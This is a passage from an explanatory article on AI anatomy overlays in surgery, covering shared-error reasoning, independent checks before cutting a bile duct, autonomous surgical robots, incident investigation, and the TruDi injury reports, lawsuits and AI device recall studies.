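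Accounts of an operation at the same hospital in May 2026 give a different impression. Human Progress quotes a description of it as the first use of AI "to support a neurosurgeon in real time during live surgery". Radio Royal's *AI helps perform brain surgery on British man in world first* says the system colour-coded important structures to help surgeons know which areas to avoid. National Health Executive's *AI guides neurosurgeons in real time during groundbreaking brain tumour surgery* refers instead to guidance for "the surgical team", and The Next Web also says the system helped the team identify nerves and blood vessels.

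The operation was probably part of the registered trial or of work leading up to it. The hospital, the type of surgery and the aims match, and The National reports that the system ran on an Nvidia IGX computer, one of the platforms named in the registration. The dates don't quite fit, but the 1 June start date in the record was an estimate, and the trial may have begun early.

The two descriptions of who used the output can also both be true. The National names Hani Marcus as the leader of the surgical team and Danyal Khan as the surgical resident leading the work. A resident is a neurosurgeon in training, so a system that showed its output to a resident could fairly be described as supporting a neurosurgeon. It might also have helped the lead surgeon indirectly, through what the team said. Or the trial team may have changed the arrangement for this operation. The public accounts don't make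 clear which of these happened, so the operation shouldn't count as evidence that a lead surgeon can safely work from an overlay. The Next Web reports that the hospital has released no accuracy or outcome figures from the operation.

An advantage of keeping the overlay away from the lead surgeon is that the surgeon reads the anatomy independently of the model. If a resident watching the tablet sees "carotid artery" where the surgeon is about to open the bone, the resident can point out the conflict. If the surgeon had seen the label first, a wrong label might have influenced the surgeon's reading too.

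The arrangement also gives the labels to the people least able to judge them. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the least experienced readers were the most easily misled, and in the pituitary image test, the medical students came to match the model almost exactly. A resident could learn the wrong anatomy from a wrong label without anyone noticing, because the lead surgeon isn't watching the screen. Junior staff may also hesitate to contradict a senior surgeon, or interrupt repeatedly because of false alarms.

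Some messages could influence surgeons more than the system's designers intend. In an interview during the research phase, Khan told The National that a surgeon may wonder whether part of the procedure is complete, and described the system as a reassurance that experts would probably start moving on at that point. Such reassurance amounts to permission to proceed, but it would be based on what usually happens at that stage, and the patient may need more done.

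Prokar Dasgupta, a professor of surgery at King's College London, argues in comments published by epocrates that AI output should differ according to each team member's role, to keep the chain of authority clear. A nurse might see the stage of the operation and the instruments likely to be needed next. Errors in this information would do little harm. The resident might see named anatomy, and the lead surgeon could bring up the same picture when the two disagree.

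The London trial should provide some evidence on this. The researchers plan about six cases to test feasibility, then 20 to 30 to refine the system and look at early safety. They will record whether the system distracts the surgeon or disrupts the team, along with the accuracy, delay and instability of its output. The trial has no comparison group, so it can reveal problems with the arrangement but can't show that the arrangement is safer than giving the surgeon the screen.

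Better evidence is needed, but how the team talks about the display may matter as much as who watches it. A resident who says "the AI has that as the cystic duct" passes on the label and its authority. If the resident instead asks "which tube is that, and where does it go?", this raises the same concern, but the surgeon has to look at the tissue to answer.

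## Checking the anatomy before an irreversible step

A surgeon who has mistaken the common bile duct for the cystic duct can usually correct the mistake before anyone clips or cuts the duct. The same is true of mistakes caught before drilling bone beside an artery or burning through a strand that might be a nerve. The final check belongs just before the irreversible step, when the dissection has exposed as much of the anatomy as it will.

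### The steps before the cut

| Step | What the team does | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop | Takes the instruments off the tissue and holds the camera still | Guideline, expert opinion |
| 2. Name it | With the overlay off, the surgeon names the structure aloud and says where each end goes | Reasoned proposal |
| 3. Check the landmarks | Goes through the critical view of safety, from the front and from behind | Guideline, expert opinion, with indirect support from studies |
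| 4. Look at the AI output | Turns the overlay on and reads out any disagreement | Reasoned proposal |
| 5. Get other evidence | If anything is doubtful, uses a test that doesn't depend on the camera picture | Guideline, strong recommendation for imaging, very weak evidence |
| 6. Decide | Proceeds, pauses to get help, or changes the operation | Guideline, mostly expert opinion |

*Safe cholecystectomy multi society practice guideline*, by Brunt, Deziel and colleagues, suggests a momentary pause before clipping or cutting any duct or artery. The guideline came from five surgical societies that met in 2018 to agree on ways to prevent bile duct injury. Brunt and colleagues found two studies of such a pause, neither of which measured injuries. The expert panel reached the required 80% agreement only after the organisers reworded the suggestion.

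The guideline asks surgeons to confirm the view in their own minds. Saying the structure's name aloud goes further by letting the assistant object. The idea of naming the structure before looking at the overlay comes from the mammography experiments, in which advice shown first influenced readers' own judgements.

The evidence for the critical view is weaker than its standing suggests. Brunt and colleagues pooled four studies in which surgeons used it and got an injury rate of two in a million, compared with 1.5 in 1,000 for an older method that identifies the duct by where it widens into the gallbladder. But the four studies covered only 5,446 operations. Even if none of those had caused an injury, the true rate could still be about one in 1,800. The guideline panel also considered the comparison badly biased. A series from Amsterdam offers better support. Of 528 patients treated there for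 duct injuries, only 33 had an operative report that documented the critical view.

Surgeons also tend to think they have the critical view of safety when they don't. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a SAGES white paper by Porter, Jorge and colleagues, cites a review in which surgeons achieved the view in four of 50 publicly available videos of robot-assisted operations. The assistant should therefore judge the three conditions too, and it may help to ask which is the least convincing.

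Other operations have different landmarks, but the surgeon can still check them before the irreversible step. For example, a spinal surgeon matches the vertebra to the original scan before opening a disc, and a gynaecologist follows the ureter past the place where the sealing device will close.

### Two opinions from one picture

When the surgeon identifies the cystic duct and the overlay then gives the same label, their agreement is weaker evidence if both tend to be wrong in the same operations. It still feels as though two observers have confirmed the anatomy.

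Suppose a surgeon misidentifies the duct in 1 of every 100 operations and the AI in 1 of every 20. These figures are illustrative, and the surgeon's error rate is deliberately high to keep the numbers readable. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in 1/100 × 1/20 of operations, or 0.5 in 1,000. Now suppose the AI's overall error rate is the same, but it errs in 60% of the operations that mislead the surgeon, because adhesions hide the duct from both. Both are then wrong in 6 operations in 1,000.

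| Per 1,000 operations (illustrative) | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon wrong | 10 | 10 |
| AI wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 0.5 | 6 |
| Surgeon and AI agree | 941 | 952 |
| Agreements that are wrong | 0.05% | 0.63% |
| Surgeon and AI disagree | 59 | 48 |
| Disagreements in which the surgeon is wrong | 16% | 8% |

The table assumes that the surgeon and the AI are choosing between the same two ducts, so they always agree when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, agreement cuts the chance of a mistake from 1% to 0.05%. If they share errors, agreement cuts the chance only to 0.63%, and if the AI erred in all ten of the operations that misled the surgeon, agreement would not reduce it at all.

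A check that is less accurate than the AI can be more useful if its errors have different causes from the surgeon's. For example, if the AI is wrong in one operation in 20, the surgeon in one in 100 and another check in one in five, the surgeon and that check would both be wrong in only two operations in 1,000, provided their errors were unrelated.

### A warning can stop the cut, but a safe label can't permit it

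In the shared-error column, disagreement raises the chance that the surgeon is wrong from 1% to 8%, while agreement barely lowers it. This is the main argument for letting an AI warning stop the surgeon but never counting an AI label of "safe" or "cystic duct" as a reason to cut. The rule for withholding labels also supports this, because a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

The rule is a reasoned proposal, but it fits the published advice. Porter and colleagues want AI visualisation to supplement surgical judgement, not replace it. Cosma and colleagues list prompting a pause as a possible use of these systems, and such a prompt can only delay a cut.

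The rule also causes needless stops. In the shared-error example, the surgeon is right in 44 of the 48 disagreements. If each needless stop takes ten minutes, they add a little over seven hours across 1,000 operations, or under half a minute per operation on average. Needless changes of plan matter more. If surgeons gave up on removing the whole gallbladder in a tenth of those 44 operations, four or five patients would have a partial removal they didn't need, and roughly one of them would probably leak bile afterwards.

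The balance is worse at realistic error rates. If the surgeon misidentifies the duct in 0.3% of operations and the AI is still wrong in 5%, there are about 40 needless stops for each real mistake that the AI catches. Surgeons would soon ignore the warnings. With an AI error rate of 0.5%, the ratio falls below three to one. The rule therefore keeps needless stops low only if the system is accurate, and using an inaccurate system only for warnings doesn't make it safe.

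There is a fair case for giving a well-tested system more weight. The rule ignores the information in agreement, which would make a mistake 20 times less likely if the errors really were independent. A surgeon operating at night, with no colleague nearby and no X-ray machine free, might reasonably want to use that information. Human judgement is also a doubtful standard to protect, because surgeons who cut the wrong duct are usually certain it is the right one.

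But the benefit depends on how often the errors coincide, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. A hospital would have to count coinciding errors in shadow mode, and it would need about 3,000 operations without one to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Even then, it would be sensible to use agreement first to spare a patient an optional test when the critical view is already complete, since using it to replace the critical view would be a much larger step.

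### Checks that use a different signal

| Check | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray of the bile ducts | Where injected dye flows | The surgeon misreads it, or some ducts don't fill |
| Fluorescent dye | The glow of bile under near-infrared light | Both ducts glow; fat and inflammation hide them |
| Ultrasound during surgery | Echoes from duct walls, and moving blood | The operator lacks practice, or gas blocks the view |
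| Nerve monitoring | A muscle's electrical response to a small current | A muscle relaxant, a displaced electrode, or current that spreads |
| Repeat registration check | Whether a known landmark appears where it should | The landmark is far from the target, or soft tissue has moved |
| A second surgeon | The same anatomy, judged afresh | The second surgeon hears the answer first, or sees the same illusion |

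To X-ray the bile ducts (cholangiography), the surgeon makes a small opening in the supposed cystic duct, passes a fine tube into it and injects dye. If it is the cystic duct, the dye should enter the main bile duct from the side, then run down to the bowel and up into both the right and left hepatic ducts. If the hepatic ducts don't fill, the tube may be in the common bile duct. In that case the opening has injured the duct, though far less than cutting through it would.

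The X-ray image comes from the flow of dye, so the adhesions that misled the surgeon and the model don't affect it in the same way. But the person reading it may be the same surgeon, already convinced of the anatomy, and Way and colleagues found that surgeons misread most of the routine X-rays that showed an injury. It helps to state what the X-ray must show before anyone looks at it.

Brunt and colleagues strongly recommend imaging, preferably by X-ray, when the anatomy is uncertain or the surgeon suspects an injury. The evidence is very weak, but they make the recommendation strong because the possible harm is so serious. In 14 studies with about 2.5 million patients, the odds of duct injury were 22% lower with an X-ray. After adjustment for risk, the reduction was 19%, and the confidence interval included no effect. In a Swedish register, patients with acute inflammation of the gallbladder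 had 56% lower odds of injury when surgeons used an X-ray or intended to. There was no difference in patients who had never had such inflammation. This is roughly what one would expect if X-rays help mainly when the anatomy is hard to see.

More recent advice goes further. *New Guideline on Cholangiography During Cholecystectomy Is Released by SAGES* (Lyons, 2026) reports that SAGES now suggests an X-ray in every keyhole gallbladder removal, as a conditional recommendation. Three months later, *Intraoperative Cholangiography Use Variation Does Not Affect Bile Duct Injury Rates* (American College of Surgeons, 2026) summarised contrary evidence from a study of 434,696 Medicare patients, whose surgeons used the X-ray never, selectively or routinely. The rate of injuries needing surgical repair didn't differ significantly between the groups, but patients of routine users had more endoscopic procedures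 on the ducts afterwards (12.0%, against 8.1% for patients of surgeons who never used it).

These findings conflict less than they seem to. If about 0.3% of the patients had an injury, chance could hide a difference of around a quarter in injury rates between surgeons who routinely used X-rays and those who never did. That is larger than the benefit in the pooled studies. The Medicare study also compared surgeons' habits, so it doesn't show what an X-ray does for a patient whose duct the surgeon can't identify, which is the situation in step 5.

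Fluorescent dye is quicker, since the anaesthetist injects indocyanine green into a vein and the surgeon only has to switch the camera to near-infrared. But bile carries the dye into both the cystic duct and the common bile duct, so both glow. The dye can show that a tube is a bile duct and not an artery, but to tell which duct it is, the surgeon has to see where the cystic duct joins the main bile duct. In one review's pooled results from 590 patients, the dye showed the cystic duct in 96% but the junction in only 72%.

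The dye also shows the ducts least well in the patients who need it most. Brunt and colleagues describe a randomised trial of 639 patients in which surgeons were about 40 to 70% less likely to detect the ducts when inflammation was moderate or severe than when it was minimal. Porter and colleagues add that the light penetrates only 5 to 10 millimetres, so fat can hide a duct, and that a fatty liver takes up less dye.

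*Intraoperative ICG Improves Safety and Outcomes in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Dali, 2026), the largest study of injuries, covers 1,266,024 American patients, 13% of whom received the dye. After statistical adjustment, patients who received the dye had fewer common bile duct injuries and fewer conversions to open surgery. However, its use rose from 1.6% of patients in 2016 to 26% in 2024, so those who received it tended to have later operations, and their surgeons may have differed in other ways.

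Randomised studies are less affected by such differences, but they are small. *Optimizing Indocyanine Green Fluorescence Cholangiography in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* covers 18 of them and finds that the dye gives better views of some ducts, especially before dissection, but there were too few injuries to compare. A journal review also titled *Robotic Cholecystectomy* reaches much the same conclusion. Larner College of Medicine's *Enhanced Visualization and Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026) describes an invited commentary in JAMA Surgery cautioning that the dye should only supplement judgement and X-ray.

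Ultrasound lets the surgeon check the anatomy without opening a duct. The surgeon lays a small probe on the tissue and follows the tube in both directions, using Doppler to pick out vessels. Brunt and colleagues cite one study with 11 duct injuries in 594 operations without ultrasound and none in 248 with it. The injury rate of nearly 2% without ultrasound is so far above normal that those operations can't have been typical. Brunt and colleagues accept ultrasound as an alternative to X-ray for surgeons with the right training.

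In thyroid surgery, the equivalent check is to touch the suspected nerve with a probe that delivers a small current, while electrodes on the breathing tube record whether the vocal cord muscle responds. No response could mean that the strand isn't the nerve, that the tube has slipped, or that a muscle relaxant hasn't worn off. Surgeons therefore stimulate the vagus nerve in the neck first. The signal from there has to travel along the recurrent laryngeal nerve, so a response shows that the whole circuit works. Even then, a response from the strand doesn't prove that it is the nerve, because a strong current can spread to a nerve beside it.

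A team using a navigation system can repeat the landmark check just before drilling. If the display is two millimetres out at the landmark, an artery that seems four millimetres away may be only two. The check detects errors caused by the head moving or someone knocking the tracker. It uses the same tracking equipment as the navigation, so it is less independent than a new scan during the operation.

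A second surgeon can look at the same view with a fresh mind, and Brunt and colleagues suggest a low threshold for calling one. Their main evidence is a study of 53,632 operations in which surgeons with about 21 years in practice had an injury rate of 0.14%, compared with 0.47% for those with about six. The study links experience with fewer injuries but didn't test the effect of a second opinion. The colleague should see the anatomy with the overlay off and be asked an open question, such as "what is this, and what does it join?" A colleague adds more by taking over the instruments and looking behind the duct than by watching a monitor.

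### When the duct stays unidentified

Sometimes none of these checks settles the question. The SAGES safety programme advises surgeons to stop before they enter a zone of significant risk and to finish the operation some other way.

For a badly inflamed gallbladder, Brunt and colleagues suggest partial removal (subtotal cholecystectomy). The surgeon opens the gallbladder away from the ducts, takes out the stones, and cuts away most of the wall. The part nearest the ducts is left in place, so the surgeon need not dissect the hepatocystic triangle or decide which tube is which. In a review of about 1,200 such operations, 0.08% of patients had a duct injury, a low rate for such difficult cases, though the recommendation rests on expert opinion.

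The usual drawback of partial removal is a bile leak, which affected 18% of patients in that review. A Dutch study compared partial with full removal after conversion to open surgery. The cystic duct leaked in 13% of patients after partial removal and 2% after full removal, and further procedures were needed in 34% and 18%, respectively. Wound infections were less common after partial removal (6% against 17%). A leak can usually be treated with a drain or a stent, so most surgeons would accept that risk to protect the main duct.

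Conversion to open surgery lets the surgeon feel the tissue and look at it directly, but it is not clear that converting is safer. Brunt and colleagues reviewed 13 studies for their guideline, found none that could answer the question, and made no recommendation. Inflammation also hides the ducts during open surgery. The guideline describes eight devastating injuries to ducts and blood vessels that happened after conversion, as the surgeon worked down from the top of a severely inflamed gallbladder. Surgeons who trained in the keyhole era may also have done few open operations, so conversion makes most sense when someone in the room has experience with them.

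The surgeon can also put a drain in the gallbladder instead of removing it, but this postpones the problem. In a Canadian study of 866 patients who went home after drainage with the gallbladder still in place, 49% were back in hospital or an emergency department with gallstone problems within a year.

Thyroid surgeons can also stop partway through an operation. If the nerve signal disappears on the first side, they can leave the second side for a later operation, so that the patient doesn't risk losing both nerves at once.

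### One operation from start to finish

In an invented case, a 61-year-old man has had pain and fever for three days. His gallbladder is swollen, inflamed and stuck to the common bile duct. *Indocyanine green fluorescence-guided surgery in acute settings* describes this arrangement as especially likely to lead to injury because it hides the critical view. The surgeon drains the gallbladder through a needle so that it can be grasped, then pulls on its neck. After 40 minutes of dissection, a tube seems to run straight into the gallbladder.

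The overlay in this hospital is off by default. The surgeon stops, holds the camera still and says "cystic duct, from the neck of the gallbladder to the main duct". The assistant asks to see the lower end, but it disappears into swollen fat near the duodenum. They go through the three conditions and none holds. The triangle is only half clear, the cystic plate isn't visible, and they can see only one of the two structures that should enter the gallbladder, so the surgeon already has enough reason not to clip.

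Then they turn the overlay on. It colours the tube solidly and labels it "cystic duct" with 97% confidence, and the label stays steady when the camera moves. The label agrees with the surgeon, but both identifications are based on a tube that seems to enter the gallbladder, and under the asymmetric rule the label changes nothing.

The surgeon pulls the gallbladder sideways to separate the ducts, but the adhesions hold. The anaesthetist gave indocyanine green before the operation, so the surgeon switches to near-infrared. The tube glows, which shows that it isn't an artery. But either duct would glow, and the surgeon can't find the junction between them, so they still can't tell which duct it is.

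Next they take an X-ray. To avoid opening a tube they can't identify, the surgeon injects the dye through the needle hole in the gallbladder and lays the tip of a metal instrument against the tube as a marker. Before the picture appears, the surgeon predicts that the marker will lie on a side branch if the tube is the cystic duct. The picture shows the marker on the main channel, though the overlay still labels the tube "cystic duct" at 97%. The real cystic duct is a short branch higher up, hidden behind the neck of the gallbladder.

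The team now knows where the real cystic duct is, but it lies in inflamed tissue right against the main bile duct. The surgeon calls a senior colleague, who looks with the overlay off and advises removing only part of the gallbladder. They open the gallbladder well away from the ducts, remove the stones and most of the wall, and leave a drain. The checks and the phone call add about 40 minutes. The patient leaks bile for eight days and needs a stent, but his main bile duct is intact.

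If a stone stuck in the neck of the gallbladder had blocked the dye, ultrasound would have been the next test. If that had failed too, the surgeon could still have removed part of the gallbladder, which doesn't require identifying the tube. And if the overlay had shown "common bile duct", that alone would have been a good reason to take the X-ray.

### Robots that cut by themselves

These steps all assume that a person makes the cut. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, writes that a robotic system "autonomously performed a cholecystectomy" in 2025. In that experiment, at Johns Hopkins University, the robot clipped and cut the duct and artery, one stage of the operation, in tissue from dead pigs. It succeeded in all eight specimens without human help, though people could correct it with instructions in ordinary language. Dead tissue doesn't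 bleed or move with breathing, and eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%.

Some reports of robots operating on live animals do not involve AI identifying anatomy. *US research team uses Unitree G1 humanoid robot to perform surgery* (Li, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which a humanoid robot removed the gallbladders of two live pigs. Human surgeons controlled it remotely, according to *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery* (Shi, 2026). The surgeons could have stopped at any moment, and the robot did not have to identify a duct.

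The closest thing to autonomous cutting in a live animal involved a different organ, the appendix. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal in four live rabbits. They trained a model on these recordings, then let it operate on four other rabbits, controlling two robot arms and the electric current that divides the tissue. It completed three of the four operations. With so few animals, the true success rate could be from about 19% to 99%.

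The surgeon told the robot which stage of the operation it was in because the vision model meant to do this failed with the endoscope used in the live operations. In gallbladder surgery, the same kind of failure could make a robot start clipping while the ducts were still covered. The researchers had also compared 31 designs in a simulator and found that the designs with smaller errors on recorded video tended to behave less safely when they controlled the instruments. Good scores on recorded video may therefore be even less reassuring for a robot than for an overlay.

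Before the current could flow, five conditions had to hold:

- The model's output for "activate" was above a threshold.
- The model had made the request twice in a row.
- The jaws of the cutting instrument were closed.
- The system was armed.
- An operator interlock allowed it.

The first two checks come from the model itself, so a confident mistake that lasted for two requests would pass both. The closed jaws show that the instrument is gripping tissue, but not which tissue. Only the last two checks let a person look at the anatomy and refuse. Those two would matter much more in a gallbladder operation, where the robot would have to tell two similar ducts apart. The person holding the interlock would also need better evidence, such as an X-ray of the ducts, than the robot's own camera picture.

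## Recording, reporting and investigating a suspected wrong label

A wrong label can get past all of these checks, and the hospital may find out only when the patient falls ill. By then the recorder may have overwritten the video and the manufacturer may have updated the software. A hospital therefore needs a plan before anything goes wrong. The following order is a reasoned proposal, not an established protocol:

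1. Treat the patient. If someone may have cut a bile duct, the team stops and calls a surgeon who specialises in repairing them. If a navigation display may have been wrong, staff look for damage near the instrument's real position, even if the operation seemed to go well.
2. Copy the raw camera video, the picture as displayed, and the system's log before anyone restarts or updates the software.
3. Set aside the instruments and trackers, and note their serial numbers and the software version.
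4. Suspend use if the same fault could injure the next patient.
5. Ask each person in the room what they saw and did, separately and before they watch the recording.
6. Report the event to the manufacturer and, where the law requires it, the regulator.
7. Reconstruct what happened.

Investigators need both the raw video and the displayed picture. The raw video shows the tissue without any colour over it, but not what the surgeon saw on the screen. The log should give each label's confidence, and record when the camera captured each frame and when the screen displayed it.

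Saving the model's full output is less practical. With ten classes and one byte per probability, a high-definition frame of about 2.07 million pixels takes 21 megabytes, or 31 gigabytes a minute at 25 frames a second. The hospital can instead log one average confidence for each labelled structure. Investigators can recover the rest by running the raw video through the same software version, if the manufacturer has kept a copy.

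### Separating the possible causes

| What the records show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The outline fits the common bile duct, but the name is "cystic duct" | Model error |
| The scan names the artery correctly, but the instrument was somewhere other than where the display put it | Registration or tracking error |
| The outline fits an earlier frame but not the one on the screen | Display delay |
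| The label was right or switched off, and the surgeon cut the wrong duct | Surgeon's independent mistake |

To identify a model error, investigators compare the label with anatomy confirmed in another way, such as during the repair operation. They then use the model's confidence to help decide what to fix. A confidence of 55% suggests that the system should have withheld the wrong label, whereas a label at 98% would have passed almost any threshold. If replaying the video gives a different label from the one the surgeon saw, the fault may lie in the live system, for example in its settings or in dropped frames.

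A wrong position can come from the registration or from a single instrument. If the registration has shifted, every instrument appears off in the same direction at that spot. If a suction tube's tip is miscalibrated by two millimetres, the other instruments appear in the right place, and the direction of the tube's error turns as the surgeon rotates it. Engineers can tell these faults apart by touching a known point with several instruments, so the hospital should keep the instruments. Engineers cannot repeat the test on the patient's original set-up after the operation, so the team should do it in the operating room if there is time.

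Delay is the easiest cause to measure. If the log shows that the system computed an outline from the frame captured at 10:42:16.3 and displayed it over the frame captured at 10:42:16.6, the outline was 0.3 seconds behind. The raw video then shows how far the tissue moved in that time.

The hardest thing to establish is whether the label influenced the surgeon. A surgeon who said "cystic duct" before the overlay came on had already made the mistake, though the matching label may have stopped them from correcting it. If nobody recorded what the surgeon thought beforehand, investigators have only the surgeon's memory, which the outcome may have altered. Knowing the outcome also affects reviewers, because a duct looks more obvious to someone who knows it was cut. Mixing the recording with others from uneventful operations, and hiding the label at first, would give a fairer test of whether a careful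 surgeon should have recognised the duct.

### The TruDi reports

The best-known reports of injuries involving AI in surgery lack most of these records. They concern TruDi, a navigation system for ear, nose and throat surgery. TruDi is intended to help surgeons navigate instruments to their target relative to a model made from a CT or MRI scan (Innolitics, 2020). Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI to the system in 2021, about three years after it went on the market.

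Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. According to these reports, one patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid, the fluid around the brain, from the nose. A surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

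Most of the injury reports allege that the display showed the wrong position for an instrument inside the patient's head, which is a different error from mislabelling tissue. Acclarent described TruDi's AI as identifying parts of the patient's anatomy and calculating the shortest valid path between two points that the doctor chooses. The AI could cause harm by misidentifying a structure and planning a path through it. But if the cross marking the instrument on the scan is in the wrong place, the first things to check are the registration, the tracker and the instrument's calibration.

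Several faults of this kind appear in recall records. A device recall can be a correction, so the product doesn't necessarily leave the hospital.

- In March 2019, before TruDi had AI, Acclarent recalled three lots of a suction instrument because the system displayed the tip's orientation incorrectly, as FDA (2020) records.
- In November 2021, a month after the company publicised the AI features, it recalled 1,543 miscalibrated suction instruments. RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021), a copy of the FDA record, lists damage to the carotid artery, a main supply of blood to the brain, among the possible results.
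- In September 2023, it found that software version 2.3.1 showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as "Software Design Change". Version 2.3.2 corrected it.
- In July 2024, the new owner, Integra LifeSciences, recalled 265 more suction instruments for incorrect calibration, according to RegDataLab's *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024).
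- In October 2025, it warned that certain revisions of an adapter might not be accurate enough when used with certain revisions of the patient tracker, a notice recorded by FDA (2025).

None of these records mentions AI. They show that TruDi could display a wrong position for ordinary reasons, both before and after the AI launch. They don't rule out the AI as a cause of the reported injuries, because nobody has publicly matched the injuries to the recalled parts.

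### Why the reports can't give a rate

Reports rose from about 2.7 a year (eight in about three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years), roughly nine times as many. This doesn't show that the rate per operation rose, because surgeons may also have used TruDi more often. If they used it in 4,000 operations before the change and 50,000 afterwards, both periods would have one report per 500 operations, or 0.2%. If they used it in only 8,000 operations afterwards, the rate would have risen from 0.2% to 1.25%. The public figures don't show which case is closer to the truth.

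People may also have become more willing to report. Companies use recall notices to ask customers to report problems, and the large recall of suction instruments came just after the AI launch, so it could have added reports to the later period. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident. But many incidents go unreported, so there may have been more than ten injuries.

FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, which describes the agency's public collection of device reports, warns that reports alone can't establish how often an event happens or what caused it. According to MedDeviceGuide, users of the newer Adverse Event Monitoring System must acknowledge that its data alone can't show changes in rates over time either. That limit applies to the TruDi figures, which people are tempted to read as a change in rate, but a ninefold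 increase is still a good reason to investigate.

The reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports linked to AI devices from 2010 to 2023. All lacked the location of the event, 73% didn't show whether a health professional had made the report, and 32% had no event date. More than 98% concerned fewer than five devices, mainly a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Babic and colleagues point out that a company may have many reports because it is unusually careful about sending them.

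Even the category of an event can be wrong. Only two of the 943 events were categorized as deaths, and in both cases the report's text indicated that the device was not responsible. A model that works as designed but performs badly on one group of patients also does not clearly fit the categories of malfunction, injury and death.

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on FDA's list of AI devices, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The clearest allegation of mislabelled anatomy concerned Sonio Detect, which is used in prenatal ultrasound rather than surgery. A report dated June 2025 claimed that the software attached the wrong names to fetal structures. The report mentioned no harm to a patient, and the manufacturer said it did not indicate a safety issue.

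An investigation can change how many errors are attributed to a device. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. The company reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to the way the data were displayed, but declined to explain every case in full, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

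### The two lawsuits

Two patients who had strokes after sinus surgery in Texas have sued Acclarent and other defendants. Both operations used a balloon to widen a sinus opening. Erin Ralph alleges that TruDi misled her surgeon in June 2022 and that damage to a carotid artery led to a clot. Her stroke became apparent only after she left hospital. This is a reason to follow up patients after a suspected position error even when they seem well. Donna Fernihough had a stroke on the day of her operation in May 2023, after what her suit describes as heavy bleeding from a carotid artery.

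One suit says TruDi was "arguably safer" before the software changes that added AI. That could be true even if the AI algorithm never made a mistake, because an update can break another part of the program. Fernihough's suit also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. That figure can't be converted into a risk for patients without knowing what the company was measuring.

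Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If so, the display may have put the instrument in the wrong place, or the surgeon may have misread an accurate display. A recording of the screen, the registration check and a test of the instrument could help to determine which happened, but a court order keeps the surgeon's records and some of the other material from the public.

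The same surgeon performed both operations. He had been a paid consultant to Acclarent since 2014, and Fernihough alleges in the suit that he warned the company about unresolved problems before it added the AI. Reuters couldn't confirm the warning, and his lawyer said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation. Two cases are too few to show whether the cause was the surgeon's technique, the equipment or something else.

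Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system, its AI and the alleged injuries. Both suits were ongoing in February 2026, so no court had yet decided what caused either stroke.

### What recalls of AI devices imply

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls between them, and 79 of those recalls (43%) came within a year of authorisation. The researchers counted every pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate recall, so one fault could add several recalls to the total.

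The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. Only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year. Lee and colleagues note that the share of recalls that came early is about twice as high as for all devices authorised by the same route, known as 510(k). This doesn't mean that companies recall AI devices twice as often. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% of AI devices had a recall, which it describes as lower than the rate for other 510(k) devices.

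The large share of early recalls may also reflect how new many of the devices were. A device that FDA cleared in 2023 had been on the market for less than two years when the researchers searched in November 2024, so any recall they found for it had to be early.

These findings are difficult to apply to surgical guidance because most AI devices analyse diagnostic images. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, of which 692 were for radiology and 43 had a recall. Lee and colleagues attributed 109 of the 182 recalls they studied to diagnostic or measurement errors, but that category is much broader than mislabelled anatomy. A recall may also show that a company found and fixed a fault, while a worse product may have no recalls because nobody has looked for its faults.

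Two of Ren and colleagues' results are more relevant to the operating room. Products that combined software with hardware, as navigation systems do, had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone, and most of that difference remained after adjustment for other features. Of the 31 devices with reported problems in how people used them, 12 had a recall (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (3.6%).

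Both studies linked missing clinical evidence to recalls. Lee and colleagues estimated that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren and colleagues found recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, though their adjusted estimates were less certain. A hospital that buys a newly authorised guidance system with no published clinical study should therefore monitor it especially closely in the first year.

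### Who may be liable

Courts have decided few cases about surgical AI. The SAGES white paper *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* applies the ordinary principles of negligence and product liability to the surgeon, the developer and the hospital. More than one of them may be responsible for the same injury.

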